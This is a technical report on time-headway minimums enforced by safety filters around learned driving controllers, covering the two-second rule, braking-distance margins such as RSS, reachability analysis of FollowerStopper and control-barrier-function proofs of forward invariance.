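# Time-headway safety margins around learned driving controllers, in one lane and in several

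## What time headway is and what a safety envelope does

Time headway is the distance between a vehicle and the one ahead of it, given in seconds instead of metres. Drivers in many countries learn it as the two-second rule. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down behind slower traffic, has used it as a setting since the 1990s. Engineers have since used it in cars driven by machine-learned software, where an independent override brakes if the headway falls below a certain number of seconds, whatever the software commands. Whether two seconds is a suitable threshold for this override is an open question, and it is harder to answer for roads with more than one lane.

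In this report, the ego vehicle is the automated car, and the leader is the nearest vehicle ahead of it in its lane. The gap is the distance in metres from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. Time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, regardless of the leader's speed. A headway of two seconds is therefore a gap of 20 m at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 40 m at 20 m/s and 60 m at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

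Unlike time headway, time to collision depends on the leader's speed. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the follower's speed minus the leader's. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, the leader at 25 m/s, and the gap is 60 m. The closing speed is 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 60/5 = 12 s. If the leader travels at 30 m/s instead, the time to collision is undefined because the cars are not approaching each other. If the leader is stationary, the time to collision is 2 s. The headway is 60/30 = 2 s in all three cases.

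Neither time headway nor time to collision is enough alone, so Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) monitored both in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*. Time to collision catches a fast approach, but it gives no warning when one car follows another closely at the same speed. Headway catches this case, where even light braking by the leader could cause a crash.

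Highway engineers usually measure headway from front bumper to front bumper, because the inverse of that time gives the number of vehicles a lane carries per hour. Green (2007), in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate*, compared this measure with the clear gap between vehicles. At 96 km/h, a clear gap of 1.0 s is 26.8 m, which gives a front-to-front headway of 1.17 s behind a car 4.7 m long and would give about 1.7 s behind an 18.3 m tractor-trailer. Most authors use "headway" and "gap" interchangeably, as Hutchinson (2008) observed in *Tailgating*, so the clear gap in a published "two seconds" can be much shorter than two seconds.

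### Where the two seconds come from

An early version of the convention set the gap at one car length, about fifteen feet, for every ten miles per hour. In *An Operational Analysis of Traffic Dynamics*, Pipes (1953) took this rule from a summary of the California Vehicle Code. Ten miles per hour is 14.67 feet per second, so the rule amounts to 15/14.67 = 1.02 s at any speed. The reasoning was that a driver can easily need a full second to see the brake lights ahead and get a foot onto the brake. Pipes turned the rule into a "law of separation", a fixed standstill distance plus a distance proportional to the follower's speed, and used it to derive how a line of cars starts and stops.

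The evidence on the change from lengths to seconds is thin. Fetch Your News' *National Safety Council recommends the 3-Second Rule* (2022), a local news item, dates the change to the 1970s and gives ease of use at different speeds as the reason. The Council, an American safety organisation, moved to three seconds in the 1990s. Seconds are easier to use because few people can judge 40 m while driving, but anyone can pick a sign, wait for the leader to pass it and count. National Highways' *Tailgating and how to avoid it* advises drivers in England to recite "Only a fool breaks the two-second rule" instead of counting.

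Official explanations of the two-second rule differ slightly. SWOV's *Headway times and road safety* (2012), a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute, bases the rule on reaction time alone, which ranges from under one second to about two, so two seconds covers most drivers. CEDR's *Distance between vehicles* (2010), a survey by Europe's road directors, gives the Dutch basis as one second of reaction plus one second of braking. That second of braking cannot mean a full stop, because at the 5 m/s² that SWOV assumes for a wet road, it reduces speed by only 18 km/h. SWOV puts an emergency stop from 120 km/h at nearly eight seconds and more than 140 m, while a two-second headway at that speed is 67 m.

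SWOV's version makes more sense. It treats the two seconds as a buffer in which to begin braking, which is enough provided the leader also needs distance to stop. Hutchinson showed that if both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally well, the follower stays clear as long as its time gap exceeds its driver's reaction time. If the speeds or braking abilities differ, the buffer no longer guarantees this.

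Germany and Switzerland have a related rule, "half the speedometer", under which drivers keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h. Since 1 m/s is 3.6 km/h, the gap in metres is 1.8 times the speed in m/s, a headway of 1.8 s. *Safe distance*, by the Finnish road-safety body Liikenneturva, recommends a gap outside towns equal in metres to the full speed in km/h. It describes this as about four seconds, although the exact headway is 3.6 s.

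| Rule of thumb | Headway | Gap at 10 m/s | Gap at 20 m/s | Gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car length per 10 mph | 1.02 s | 10 m | 20 m | 31 m |
| Half the speedometer | 1.8 s | 18 m | 36 m | 54 m |
| Two seconds | 2 s | 20 m | 40 m | 60 m |
| Three seconds | 3 s | 30 m | 60 m | 90 m |
| Whole speedometer | 3.6 s | 36 m | 72 m | 108 m |

All of these rules set a gap proportional to speed, but the largest gap is more than three times the smallest. The rules also depend on conditions. Half the speedometer is for normal visibility, and the distance must be considerably larger in fog, according to DEKRA's *Driving in the fog*. The British Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* recommends at least two seconds on fast roads, at least double that in the wet and up to ten times as much on ice. *Drivers*, in the National Safety Council's magazine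 *Safety+Health*, recommends three seconds in ideal conditions and one more for each hazard, so snow, a bad surface and rush-hour traffic together require six. An override with a fixed two-second gap ignores these conditions unless someone has built them back in.

People seem to naturally keep a following distance proportional to their speed. Taieb-Maimon and Shinar (2001), in *Minimum and comfortable driving headways*, asked drivers to follow a car at speeds from 50 to 100 km/h, first at the minimum safe distance and then at a comfortable one. Drivers held a constant time headway under each instruction, but the headways were short, with medians of 0.7 s and 1.0 s according to Hutchinson.

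Cruise-control engineers also settled on a distance that grows with speed, but for a different reason. Studies in the mid-1990s ruled out a constant distance, which would fit more cars on the road, because it fails basic stability requirements, as Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) recount in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*. A constant time gap performs better and is now the most common strategy. The review cites a range of 0.8 to 2.2 s from the international standard ISO 15622 and 1.8 s from the guidelines of the German motoring club ADAC.

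### A target and a minimum

In a cruise controller the headway is a target. The usual formula, as in *Physics-augmented models to simulate commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems* (2021), is

desired gap = d₀ + t_h · v

where d₀ is the spacing at standstill, t_h the chosen headway and v the ego vehicle's speed. This is Pipes's law of separation in other letters. The controller slows the car when the gap is too small and lets it catch up when the gap is too large, and in ordinary traffic the actual gap wanders to both sides of the target. Nobody counts a moment at 1.7 s as a failure of a system set to 1.8.

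An enforced minimum restricts only gaps that are too short. If the limit is 60 m, a gap of 59 m is a violation, but a gap of 80 m requires no action.

Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, put a target and a minimum into a single controller and kept them strictly apart. Half the speedometer was the hard constraint, D ≥ v/2, with D in metres and v in km/h. The driver's chosen speed was the soft objective. At every instant an optimisation selects the force at the wheels, with a slack term that lets the car miss its chosen speed and no such slack for the distance. Behind a slow leader, then, the car gives up the speed and keeps the gap. (The "control barrier function" of the title is a function that is non-negative where the car is allowed to be and yields a limit on the command that keeps it there.)

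A headway of 1.8 s is used both as a recommended cruise-control setting and as a minimum the car must never go below. Evidence for one use does not carry over to the other, because a good target gives a comfortable ride and smooth traffic, while a good minimum prevents crashes without constant interference. Setting both to the same value would be a mistake in any case, since a controller that hovers around 1.8 s would spend much of its time below the limit, and the override would brake repeatedly in harmless traffic. A car set to 0.8 s, the bottom of the ISO range, would constantly conflict with a two-second override.

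### Why put a filter around a learned controller

A learned controller is a driving policy produced by training rather than by rules an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle or brake commands. In imitation learning, the network learns to match recordings of human drivers. NVIDIA trained its lane-keeping network PilotNet on 72 hours of such recordings. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, mostly in simulation, and adjusts to increase a numerical reward. Car-following suits reinforcement learning because the inputs are a few distances and speeds and the reward is easy to write. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a cruise controller trained this way that the CIRCLES project tested outside simulation, within a fleet of 100 vehicles.

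Kuutti and colleagues gave two reasons in 2021 why it is hard to predict what a learned driving controller will do. Engineers cannot work out the policy by inspecting the network, and they cannot test it in every situation that may arise on the road. Low prediction error on recorded data does not necessarily mean good driving either, and models trained by imitation often perform worse in situations unlike those they were trained on.

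One way to make a learned driving controller safer is to let it choose manoeuvres and leave steering and braking to conventional code. The other is to let the controller drive and place a small rule-based component, called a safety filter, between it and the brakes. The filter is also called a shield, a supervisor or, by Kuutti, a safety cage. It enforces a safety envelope, the set of situations that the car should never leave, and changes the controller's command only when that command would take the car outside the envelope.

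Kuutti's cage sets a minimum level of braking, on a scale from 0 to 1, based on headway. Above 1.6 s it requires no braking. At 1.6 s it requires at least 0.2, at 1.0 s at least 0.5, and at 0.5 s full braking, with the minimum rising linearly between these points. A parallel rule for time to collision begins at 2.5 s and reaches full braking at 1.0 s. The car receives the network's own brake command or one of the two minimums, whichever is largest, so the cage can add braking but never reduce it.

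In the earlier example, with cars at 30 and 25 m/s, the cage does nothing when the gap is 60 m. If the gap shrinks to 36 m, the headway falls to 1.2 s and the cage requires braking of at least 0.4, even though the time to collision is still a comfortable 7.2 s. The car then brakes at 0.4 even if the network commands less. If the car ahead is stationary and 60 m away, the headway is 2.0 s and the headway rule requires no braking, but the time-to-collision rule requires 0.25.

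A safety envelope is attractive because an engineer can verify a few lines like these with traditional methods, and the result holds for any network underneath. But safety then depends on the envelope. If the sensors misjudge the gap, or 1.6 s is too short for the speeds involved, the car can crash even when the envelope works as designed.

### The two questions

The enforced minimum can be a time headway, which needs only a distance and the car's own speed. The gap it requires grows with speed, and every licensed driver understands it. However, it ignores the leader's speed, so the stationary car in the example has the same headway as a leader moving at full speed. The main alternative is a braking-distance margin, the gap needed to stop without contact if the leader brakes hard. This margin accounts for both cars' speeds, the reaction time and the strength of both cars' brakes, but somebody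 has to supply those numbers, and the ego vehicle cannot measure how hard another car is able to brake. The two ideas often go under one name. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023), a company page about a safety model for automated cars, presents the model's first rule, a braking-distance margin, as a mathematical formulation of the two-second rule.

Headway rules still assume, as Pipes did, that cars stay in a single line. On a motorway, a vehicle from another lane can move into the gap and become the new leader, a manoeuvre known as a cut-in. If a 5 m car moves into the middle of a 60 m gap, it leaves 27.5 m in front of the ego vehicle, which at 30 m/s is a headway of 0.9 s. That is far below the minimum of a two-second envelope, although the learned controller has done nothing wrong. National Highways mentions that human drivers can also end up tailgating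 because someone has cut in on them. A longer minimum headway may even make cut-ins more frequent. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) raises the concern that large headways under cruise control may attract more lane changes from the adjacent lanes.

When the ego vehicle changes lanes, it is no longer obvious which vehicle is the leader. Green imagines a driver with one vehicle 100 feet ahead in the old lane and another 80 feet ahead in the new one, and asks whether the nearer one starts to count when any part of the car, more than half of it, or all of it is over the line. At 20 m/s, the headway is 1.5 s to the first vehicle and 1.2 s to the second, so the choice determines whether a filter with a limit between the two brakes partway through the lane change. During overtaking, the vehicle that matters most may be one that headway to the leader doesn't measure, such as one coming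 up from behind in the next lane or, on a two-way road, one heading straight for the ego vehicle.

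## How much distance braking needs, and when a constant headway supplies it

Suppose the leader brakes hard and does not let up until it has stopped. The ego vehicle carries on at its old speed for a reaction time, then brakes to a stop too. To avoid contact, the gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so

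needed gap = v·ρ + v²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L)

where v, ρ and b are the ego vehicle's speed, reaction time and braking rate, and v_L and b_L are the leader's speed and braking rate.

If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally well, the last two terms cancel, leaving v·ρ. Hutchinson's result follows: a constant headway equal to the reaction time provides exactly the distance needed. With a two-second headway, a driver who reacts in one second has a second to spare, and an automated car that reacts in half a second has one and a half.

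Human reaction time varies with the situation. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) found that drivers in rear-end emergencies typically began to brake less than a second after the leader's image was growing fast enough to signal danger, and sooner when the situation was more urgent. Earlier estimates of 1.5 s or more were timed from the hazard itself, for example from when the brake lights came on. An automated car's reaction time depends on its sensors, software and brakes, and its manufacturer can measure it.

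### Unequal brakes and unequal speeds

When both vehicles travel at the same speed but brake differently, the needed headway is ρ + (v/2)(1/b − 1/b_L), which grows with speed if the leader can brake harder. An ego vehicle that reacts in ρ = 0.5 s and brakes at b = 6 m/s², behind a leader that brakes at b_L = 8 m/s², needs a headway of 0.5 + v/48 seconds, or about 0.8 s at 15 m/s and 1.1 s at 30 m/s. The needed gap nearly triples over that range, from 12 m to 34 m, while a constant headway would only double the gap. A constant headway of two seconds is still more than enough at these speeds, because the needed headway reaches two seconds only at 72 m/s (259 km/h).

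A slower leader requires a larger gap, because it travels less far while it brakes. For a stationary obstacle, the gap must cover the ego vehicle's whole stopping distance. At 30 m/s this is 90 m, with 15 m travelled during the reaction time and 75 m during braking, which corresponds to a headway of 3 s.

| Leader | Needed at 15 m/s | Needed at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed, equal brakes | 7.5 m (0.5 s) | 15 m (0.5 s) |
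| Same speed, better brakes | 12 m (0.8 s) | 34 m (1.1 s) |
| Two-thirds of the speed, better brakes | 20 m (1.3 s) | 65 m (2.2 s) |
| Stationary | 26 m (1.8 s) | 90 m (3.0 s) |
| *Two-second rule supplies* | *30 m* | *60 m* |

At 30 m/s, a two-second gap is too short for any leader slower than about 22 m/s (79 km/h). For a stationary obstacle, the needed headway is 0.5 + v/12 seconds, so the two-second rule falls short above 18 m/s (65 km/h). If an override at 30 m/s triggers only when the headway to a stationary car has fallen to two seconds, the ego vehicle hits that car at 19 m/s (68 km/h).

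A fixed limit on time to collision has the same weakness, because time to collision and headway are equal when the obstacle is stationary. The time-to-collision rule in Kuutti's safety cage takes effect at 2.5 s, which is 75 m at 30 m/s. Because the rule starts with light braking, a car whose maximum braking is 6 m/s² would not stop in time.

British advice to drivers contains both margins. In a leaflet on tailgating, Driving for Better Business (2020) tells drivers never to get closer than the overall stopping distance, which it gives for a dry road as 23 m (1.7 s) at 30 mph, 36 m (2.0 s) at 40 mph and 53 m (2.4 s) at 50 mph. It also quotes the two-second rule, which gives the same distance at 40 mph (again 18 m/s) but less than the stopping distance at higher speeds.

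### The RSS rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the Mobileye model whose first rule the company likens to the two-second rule, uses the same subtraction with a more pessimistic start. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, suppose that the ego vehicle is accelerating as hard as it can when the leader brakes, and continues to do so until it reacts. The smallest safe gap is then

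d_min = max{0, v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_L²/(2b_max)}

Here a is the ego vehicle's greatest acceleration during the reaction time, b_min is the weakest braking it will apply afterwards, and b_max is the hardest braking it allows for in the leader. With an acceleration of 3 m/s² and the other numbers as before, the gap at 30 m/s rises from 34 m to 42 m, a headway of 1.4 s. Almost all of the extra 8 m comes from braking from 31.5 m/s instead of 30. This worst-case assumption is reasonable for a learned controller, since nobody can rule out that the network will accelerate the car at the wrong moment.

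Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below d_min. With several lanes, the definition also includes a lateral distance. During the reaction time, the ego vehicle may then do anything that keeps its acceleration at or below a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. Each dangerous period starts from a gap of d_min, which is enough to prevent a collision during that period even if the leader brakes at b_max to a standstill. No collision can happen outside dangerous periods either, because the gap would first have to fall below d_min.

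*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated this proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It also showed that the formula is optimal, meaning that if the cars start any closer than d_min, some behaviour within the assumptions leads to a crash. Under those assumptions, the distance a constant headway gives is therefore too short or longer than necessary unless it equals d_min.

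The proof does not depend on how the car chooses its acceleration when the gap is safe. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), by the same team, points out that the response can therefore be added to any driving policy, and applies it to human drivers. In that application, sudden hard braking without warning can itself cause a crash, because the car behind may not react in time. The paper therefore limits how fast the deceleration can change, so that braking builds up gradually, and enlarges the safe gap accordingly. A car at 30 m/s that takes one second to build up to 6 m/s² needs about 15 m more to stop than one that brakes at full strength at once, which is as much as another half-second of reaction time would add.

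### What slopes, ice and other people's brakes do to the formula

The RSS formula compares only where the two cars stop. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, noticed that this misses some collisions when the ego vehicle has the better brakes, a case outside the original proof. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s², behind a truck that travels at 25 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². If the ego vehicle does not accelerate during the reaction time, the formula gives a safe distance of 8.75 m. But three seconds after the truck begins to brake, when the two speeds are equal, the ego vehicle has gained 12.5 m on it, so it would already have hit the truck. Koopman and colleagues therefore added a term for this case, based on the moment of equal speed. *ScenePilot* (2026), on generating dangerous test scenarios, likewise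 includes the condition that the gap must never become negative while both cars brake.

This correction is small compared with what the road can do to the braking rates. Tyres can push against the road with at most the friction coefficient μ times the force that presses them onto it. On a slope, part of the car's weight pulls it downhill and the rest presses it onto the road a little less firmly, so on a descent of angle θ

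b = g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ)

where g is 9.81 m/s². On dry asphalt with μ = 0.8, a 10% descent reduces the best possible braking from 7.8 to 6.8 m/s². On ice with μ = 0.1, the same descent reduces it to zero, and the car cannot slow down at all. Bends also use up grip, because the force that turns the car comes from the same tyres. At 20 m/s, a bend with a radius of 200 m takes 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is slightly more than snow with μ = 0.2 can provide even without braking.

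A slippery surface increases the needed gap much more when only the follower is on it than when both cars are. If both braking rates in the earlier example fall to a quarter, to 1.5 and 2 m/s², a follower at the leader's speed needs a headway of 1.75 s at 15 m/s and 3 s at 30 m/s. A two-second rule still works in town but not on the motorway. Koopman and colleagues describe a leader that brakes on tyre tracks cleared of snow while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 1.5 m/s², the needed gap at 30 m/s is 259 m, or 8.6 s.

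The leader's braking rate is also hard to know on a dry road. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but some owners fit better tyres and brakes, and the strength of the driver's leg makes a difference. The ego vehicle's own brakes may be worn, hot or wet. Conditions can also change during braking, as when a car starts to brake on dry road and then slides onto ice. The assumptions fail entirely if the leader hits a fallen boulder and stops dead, or swerves aside to reveal a much slower vehicle.

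Using worst-case values for every parameter makes the required gap very long. Koopman and colleagues tabulated the RSS gap for two cars at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and various braking rates. With the ego vehicle on ice and the leader on a good surface, the gap is more than half a kilometre, a headway of over 20 s. The Highway Code's tenfold gap on ice comes to nearly the same figure, 500 m at 25 m/s. But a driver applies the factor of ten only on ice, while a car built for the global worst case would keep the half-kilometre gap in all conditions.

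Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, which they call micro operational design domains. One region might be flat, dry motorway, and another an icy hill. Each has its own bounds on braking and therefore its own proven gap, and the car switches between them as conditions change. The proof holds within each region, but the car may still pick the wrong one. Evidence can help it choose, since freezing air and recent rain are reasons to assume ice before anyone has seen any.

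*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea in the CARLA driving simulator. Every two seconds, an image-interpreting model uses the front camera view to classify the road as dry, wet or snow-covered. The car uses the matching friction coefficient (0.8, 0.4 or 0.2) in an RSS-type formula and adds a margin when visibility is poor. In 54 runs in which the leader braked to a halt, this adaptive envelope succeeded every time, while a fixed envelope set for a dry road and clear visibility succeeded in 82%. On snow, the fixed envelope failed in half of its runs.

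These failures are weak evidence about following distance, however. The fixed gap was usually long enough to stop behind the leader, and the car failed on snow because it steered and braked harder than the surface allowed and left its lane. The wet-road result is more relevant because the added gap let the car brake gently and left grip for steering, but the fixed and adaptive envelopes produced different outcomes in only one run in 18.

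### A controller that passed its safety analysis and drove too close

The opposite error is to choose assumptions so favourable that almost any gap passes. FollowerStopper is a controller designed to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. It compares the gap with three thresholds, each of which is a fixed distance plus a term for closing speed:

threshold = ω + (closing speed)²/(2α)

The closing-speed term is zero when the leader is pulling away. The controller commands a stop below the lowest threshold and the desired speed above the highest. In between, it blends these two commands with the leader's speed. The thresholds have no term for the ego vehicle's own speed. This mattered little in the original field experiments, where speeds never exceeded 8 m/s.

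In *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper*, Chou, Gibson and colleagues (2021) examined whether the controller would be safe at up to 30 m/s. Reachability analysis treats following as a game in which the leader accelerates and brakes, within limits, to cause a collision, while the controller reacts according to its rules. The safe set consists of the starting situations from which the leader can never cause a collision. The team computed this set and compared it with more than 1,100 miles of driving by one person. Every recorded situation lay inside the set, so FollowerStopper was safe by a criterion of distance alone.

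In simulations behind leaders from the recordings, the controller followed at about 5 m at low speed. At high speed it also kept a short gap, where the human driver had left a much longer one. A gap of 5 m is a headway of 0.5 s at 10 m/s but only 0.17 s at 30 m/s. The braking formula explains how such a controller can pass the analysis, which included a lag in the car's response but no separate reaction time, and took the limits on the leader's braking from the driving data. When ρ is close to zero and the brakes are similar, the formula requires almost no gap between cars at equal speeds.

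Chou and colleagues fixed this with a time headway. They redefined an unsafe state as any headway below 0.4 s, and the original controller failed under this criterion. They then added to each threshold the ego vehicle's speed multiplied by a headway, using headways of 0.4, 1.2 and 1.8 s. The modified controller passed, which guarantees that the headway never falls below 0.4 s. In simulation, it left longer gaps at higher speeds, as the human driver had.

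But the figure of 0.4 s is just the shortest headway that one driver happened to keep, and it has no basis in braking. At 30 m/s it gives a gap of 12 m, about a third of what the earlier example with unequal brakes requires. The team also concludes that the new controller is theoretically as safe as a human driver, because all the human data lie within its safe set. This shows only that the controller could take over from any of the recorded situations. The change has not become standard either. *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road* (2025), which studies the controller's behaviour under a known delay, uses thresholds that depend only on relative speed.

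### One measured number or several assumed ones

Mobileye presents the two-second rule as an intuitive way for people to leave a safe distance without calculating speeds, reaction times and braking capability. An automated car can calculate, so it does not need the rule for convenience. The better argument for headway is that RSS needs the leader's braking strength, which the ego vehicle cannot measure. The table shows how much the leader's hardest braking matters when both cars travel at 30 m/s and the ego vehicle again reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², without accelerating first.

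| Hardest braking allowed for in the leader | Needed gap | Headway |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 15 m | 0.5 s |
| 8 m/s² | 34 m | 1.1 s |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1.5 s |
| Unlimited | 90 m | 3.0 s |

With the last value, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values. A later Mobileye white paper, *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, leaves the values to discussion among industry, standards bodies and regulators.

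The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard, IEEE 2846, on what an automated car should assume about other road users. IEEE (2022) introduced it with this same example, contrasting a leader's theoretical worst-case braking with what is reasonably foreseeable. The standard names the assumptions to consider, and IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* describes ways to find their values. Koopman's co-author Jack Weast, who worked on the standard, said in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that the group "had to get rid of the idea of perfect safety", because a perfectly safe car would drive at 5 mph or not at all.

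A headway limit also depends on these assumptions, but leaves them unstated. At 30 m/s behind a leader at the same speed, a two-second headway is enough for an ego vehicle with the reaction time and brakes above even if the leader brakes at 15 m/s², far beyond what ordinary cars can do. It is also enough if the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle can brake at only 4.4 m/s². Two seconds therefore leaves a large reserve for steady following on a dry road, which gives an engineer who is unsure about the brakes good reason to prefer it. But an override that enforces this headway will often brake when there is no physical need. In the example with better brakes, the two-second limit requires 26 m more than the formula does.

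A controller can also avoid crashes easily by keeping long gaps, which a collision count alone would not reveal. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the driving software Autoware.Universe followed a leader through 120 runs without a collision, but its minimum headway while cruising had a median of 8.51 s, which the assessment graded as ultra-conservative.

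Ignoring the leader's speed is much harder to defend than ignoring how hard it can brake. The car needs that speed anyway to compute time to collision, and at 30 m/s an error of 1 m/s in it changes the needed gap by less than 4 m. Ignoring it can make the gap wrong by 56 m, which is the difference between the gaps needed behind a stationary leader and behind one at the same speed as the car. A sensible compromise is to keep a headway as a reserve for uncertain braking and add a term for the leader's lower speed. The modified FollowerStopper does roughly this, but its closing-speed term is enough only if the leader holds its speed, so the headway has to cover any braking by the leader. Yang and colleagues reach the same compromise by starting from the full RSS formula and adding a buffer proportional to speed when visibility is poor.

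## What control theory proves about an enforced headway

An override that enforces a minimum headway needs the leader's speed, even though headway is calculated without it. The override must begin braking before the gap becomes too short, and it has less time to do so when the car is closing on the leader quickly. Control theory gives a formula for how hard to brake and proves, under several assumptions, that the headway then never falls below the minimum. The most doubtful assumption is that the brakes can deliver any deceleration the formula requires.

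### From a limit on the gap to a limit on acceleration

If the minimum headway is T seconds, the usual control barrier function is

h = gap − T·v

The quantity h is the number of metres by which the gap exceeds the minimum. It is positive inside the safety envelope, zero on the boundary and negative outside. With T = 2 s and a speed of 30 m/s, the minimum gap is 60 m, so a gap of 65 m gives h = 5 m.

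A filter can change h only through the ego vehicle's acceleration, a. The gap grows at the rate v_L − v, and the speed v grows at the rate a, so the rate of change of h is

ḣ = v_L − v − T·a

Braking makes a negative and therefore pushes h up, because a slower car needs a smaller gap. The barrier condition is

ḣ ≥ −k·h

where k is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. It lets the reserve h shrink, but each second by no more than a fraction k of what is left. With k = 0.1 per second and h = 5 m, the reserve may shrink by at most 0.5 m per second. Putting the expression for ḣ into this condition and solving for a gives a cap on acceleration:

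a ≤ (v_L − v)/T + (k/T)·(gap − T·v)

The filter applies either this cap or the controller's command, whichever is lower.

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, the leader travels at 25 m/s, and the gap is 65 m. The closing speed contributes −5/2 = −2.5 m/s² and the reserve contributes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 m/s², so the cap is −2.25 m/s². If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the car brakes at 2.25 m/s² instead. If the controller commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At a gap of 200 m the cap is +4.5 m/s², which is more than a controller would normally command, so the filter has no effect.

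In its general form, the filter searches the commands that satisfy the barrier condition for the one closest to the controller's. Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023) show in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* that with a single input, such as acceleration, this search reduces to choosing the lower of two numbers.

### Why the headway stays above the minimum

The proof is short. Under the barrier condition, the product h·e^(kt) can never decrease, because its rate of change is (ḣ + k·h)·e^(kt), and the condition makes the bracket zero or positive. It follows that

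h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−kt)

A reserve that is positive at the start can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative, so a car that starts inside the envelope stays inside it. This property is called forward invariance. The argument does not use the leader's acceleration. If the leader brakes, v_L falls and the cap falls with it.

In 1942, Mitio Nagumo published a condition for staying inside a set: h must not be decreasing whenever it is zero. This is enough to check a finished controller but is little help in designing one, because it doesn't specify what the car should do before it reaches the boundary. Some later methods required that h never decrease, which would forbid a car from closing up on its leader at constant speed even from half a kilometre away.

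Ames and colleagues relaxed that requirement in 2014 and used cruise control as their example, with the half-the-speedometer rule (T = 1.8 s) as the limit. Their original barrier function was a logarithm of h that grows to infinity at the boundary of the safe envelope, so it is undefined once the car is outside. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) added the version above, which uses h itself and still gives a braking command outside the envelope.

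Later papers have followed this example. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes headway as a common measure of safe distance in barrier functions, and *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (2025) uses a headway barrier for lorries in emergency braking. The platoon design sets a target headway of 1.0 s, well above its minimum of 0.6 s.

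### Why headway suits the method

Much of the template's popularity comes from the speed term in h. Acceleration is the rate of change of speed, so it appears in ḣ and the condition directly limits the command. If h used distance alone, say h = gap − 5 m, its rate of change would be v_L − v, which contains no acceleration. The condition would then not directly limit the command, because braking changes the gap only by first changing the speed.

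Engineers can get round this by building an extended function, which adds a multiple of the original h to its rate of change and keeps the sum positive. For a minimum distance d and a time constant T, the extended function is

v_L − v + (gap − d)/T

Keeping it positive means keeping the time to reach distance d above T seconds. Molnar and colleagues call this time the time to conflict, and it equals the time to collision when d is zero. The resulting cap depends on the leader's acceleration, which is hard to measure with range sensors, though the leader could send it by radio. The headway cap depends only on the gap and the two speeds.

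This convenience depends on assuming the car can set its acceleration instantly, but real brakes take time to build up force. If the controller instead commands jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, headway needs an extended function too.

Molnar and colleagues also compare the minimum gaps that the three measures require. With the same standstill distance d and the same T, these are d for distance, d + T·v for headway and d + T·(v − v_L) for time to conflict. Headway is the strictest, so enforcing it also guarantees the other two limits if neither car reverses, the two time constants are equal and the car starts with a safe headway.

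The equal time constants matter. The safety cage of Kuutti and colleagues needs both its headway rule and its time-to-collision rule because their thresholds differ (1.6 s and 2.5 s, respectively). The strictest margin in the comparison may still not be strict enough, because the comparison does not include a braking-distance margin.

A conventional cruise controller may not need a filter. It responds to the gap and the speed difference with fixed strengths, called gains, and Molnar and colleagues worked out which gains keep the headway safe. The range of safe gains narrows as the maximum speed rises. In their simulation of a leader making an emergency stop, one set of gains maintained the minimum headway of 1.67 s and another did not. Adding the filter to the failing controller restored the guarantee. A neural network has no such pair of gains to check, so the filter is the remaining option.

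### How k sets the start of braking

Suppose the learned controller simply holds its speed and never brakes. The filter steps in when the cap falls to zero, which happens at

gap = T·v + (v − v_L)/k

A larger k therefore makes the vehicle brake later and harder. The table shows this for an ego vehicle that starts at 30 m/s with T = 2 s, behind a leader at constant speed. The last row is the limiting case, in which the filter does nothing until the headway reaches two seconds.

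| k (per second) | Leader at 25 m/s: braking begins | Hardest braking | Stationary leader: braking begins | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 m | 0.3 m/s² | 360 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 70 m | 0.9 m/s² | 120 m | 5.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 65 m | 1.3 m/s² | 90 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| Boundary only | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² | 60 m | 15 m/s² |

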